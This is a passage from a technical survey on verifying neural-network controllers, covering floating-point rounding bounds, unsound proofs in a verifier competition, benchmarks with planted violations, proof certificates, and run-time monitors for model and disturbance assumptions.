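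These networks were built to deceive, and rounding errors in an ordinary controller are usually tiny. The substitution rule for simplified controllers can cover them, with the real-number network as the stand-in and the running program as the real controller. Standard error analysis supplies ε. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · S

in 32-bit arithmetic, where S is the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For a neuron that adds 21 terms with S = 50, this is about 0.00006, and rounding the products adds a little more. Carrying these errors through all the layers gives a bound on the error in the action. For the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the formula gives about 4, which covers both possible results. A proof that included this error would therefore fail on a network that depended on such a sum. The formula assumes that the hardware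 really uses 32-bit precision throughout.

Szász and colleagues suggest more precise remedies. If the program always adds in the same known order, the verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding. The program can also use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound. Jia and Rinard likewise recommend either modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the deployed program or using quantized networks, which avoid it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests whether general software verifiers can check the network's code directly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with rounding in certificates based on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

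### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. The organizers of the network verifier competition usually do not know the correct answer in advance, so they rely on disagreement between tools to find errors. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid violation, the proof was wrong. A wrong proof goes undetected if no tool finds a violation.

In 2026 the organisers recorded 1,135 penalised answers in the main track:

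| Tool | Penalised answers | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Text classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Text classification (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Text classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts in images (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

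The other five tools had no penalties. The count includes both wrong proofs and reported violations without a valid input, and the bug in Agate's counterexamples accounts for much of the total. A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 text-classification problems correctly, but its 86 penalties left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero on that benchmark.

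The penalty still does not force tools to be sound, because guessing raises a tool's score on average if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers are based on sampling, received credit for 204 of them and was penalised for only two answers of any kind.

Some benchmarks are unlikely to expose a wrong proof. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark removed most instances in which a standard attack found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for the whole benchmark, and the organisers later found these results unsound. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported proofs for 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the competition cannot confirm them because no tool reported a violation.

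Benchmarks with known answers help reveal soundness errors in verifiers. The logic-puzzle networks in the table encode 100 formulas, and their designer knows for each one whether a violation exists. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead planted violations in 26 trained networks. They trained the networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby, then kept only the 206 violations that strong attacks could not find. In the two networks they examined, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that gave the correct answer, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

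These networks exposed false proofs from three well-known tools. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace small blocks of values with their average. Both used the auto_LiRPA library, whose code assumed, without checking, that neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps. On one network with nine planted violations, each tool falsely reported all nine instances as proved in one of its modes. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, because it came from the library they shared. The developers have since fixed the library. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 90 to 100% of the instances on three other networks, for reasons its developers could not fully establish.

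This kind of test can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. ACT adds a check during verification that compares sampled runs of the network with the bounds ACT has computed. A sample outside the bounds proves that the bounds are wrong.

### Proofs that another program can check

Proof certificates, which could replace the axiom that Vehicle exports to a proof assistant, let a much smaller program check a verifier's answer. The network from the first section that computes |z| shows what a certificate contains. The claim is that its output y is at most 1.5 for z between −1 and 1:

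- If z ≥ 0, then y = z. A violation needs z > 1.5, which contradicts z ≤ 1.
- If z ≤ 0, then y = −z. A violation needs −z > 1.5, which contradicts −z ≤ 1.

The certificate lists the two cases and, for each, the inequalities that contradict each other. For larger networks, the contradiction comes from a weighted sum of many inequalities, and the certificate lists the weights. Finding the weights may take hours of optimisation, but checking them takes only arithmetic, which the checker can do with exact fractions. The check is valid however the verifier found the weights, even if the verifier has bugs elsewhere.

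The main drawback of certificates is their size. Every case that branch and bound creates needs its own contradiction, so a proof with a million cases has a million entries to store and check. Isac and colleagues, who added certificates to Marabou in 2022, reported that producing them added little running time on the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier itself must produce the certificate, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, certificates cannot be used to test the many tools that do not produce them. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

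The need for certificates may grow as AI writes more of the verifiers. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote the competition's second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances without a penalised answer, but this record has the same limits as every other tool's. If Vibecheck produced certificates, nobody would have to trust its code, but the certificates would still prove statements about real numbers and would not cover rounding in the deployed program.

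### When the plant differs from the model

Every closed-loop proof assumes that the plant follows given equations, and some benchmarks use equations that are only approximate. LSNC-ReLU, a competition benchmark on the stability of a flying quadrotor, replaces the usual equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 violations, but the proofs apply only to the motion as the network approximates it.

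A proof about an imitation of the quadrotor's equations carries over to the original equations only if the imitation's error is bounded. Suppose the imitation's next state is always within ε of the true one, and the Lyapunov function V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The true next value of V is then at most Lε higher than the predicted one, so the verifier has to prove that the predicted value falls by more than Lε at every step. This is impossible very close to the target, where V is already near its minimum, so the proof can only guarantee that the quadrotor reaches a small region around the target. The original equations are also an approximation of a real quadrotor, and only measurements can supply a bound on that error. The same applies to an image generator that stands in for a camera.

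Disturbance bounds can be unrealistically small. The unicycle benchmark allows an unknown error of at most 0.0001 in the vehicle's acceleration. A road with a 1% slope changes the acceleration by about 0.1 m/s², a thousand times as much. Proofs can also depend on assumptions about other traffic, like the aircraft proofs that hold only when intruders fly level.

A run-time monitor can check such assumptions while the system operates. In the one-variable system from the section on invariants,

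x⁺ = 1.2x + π(x) + d,

the proof assumed that |d| ≤ 0.1. After every step the monitor knows the old state, the action and the new state, so it can compute

d = x⁺ − 1.2x − π(x)

and raise an alarm if |d| exceeds 0.1. With real sensors, the threshold also has to allow for measurement errors.

The alarm comes after the disturbance has acted, so the proof needs a safety margin. In this system, the next state has magnitude at most 0.5 + 0.2 + |d|, so the interval from −1 to 1 remains invariant for disturbances up to 0.3. A disturbance of 0.2 triggers the alarm while the state is still provably safe, but one of 0.5 could push the state to 1.2 before the monitor can detect it.

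The monitor also detects some errors in the equations. If the state actually grows by 40% per step instead of the modeled 20%, the difference appears as an extra disturbance of 0.2x. At x = 1 this can trigger the alarm, but at x = 0.1 it is only 0.02 and may go unnoticed. ModelPlex, the technique that extracts the permitted actions from a control envelope, can generate monitors for the plant in a similar way.

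After an alarm, the system needs a fallback that is safe without the broken assumption. The first cruise-control envelope assumes that the lead car drives at a constant speed. If it does, a gap of 39 at a closing speed of 80 shrinks by 32 under full braking at 100, so the fallback works. If the lead car brakes at 50, the closing speed falls by only 50 per second, and the following car would need a gap of 64 to avoid a collision. The cars collide after 0.6 seconds, even if the monitor reacts immediately and the following car brakes fully. The remedy here is a model in which the lead car may brake at any time, like the one Prebet and colleagues used for highway driving. The envelope then keeps a larger gap from the start.
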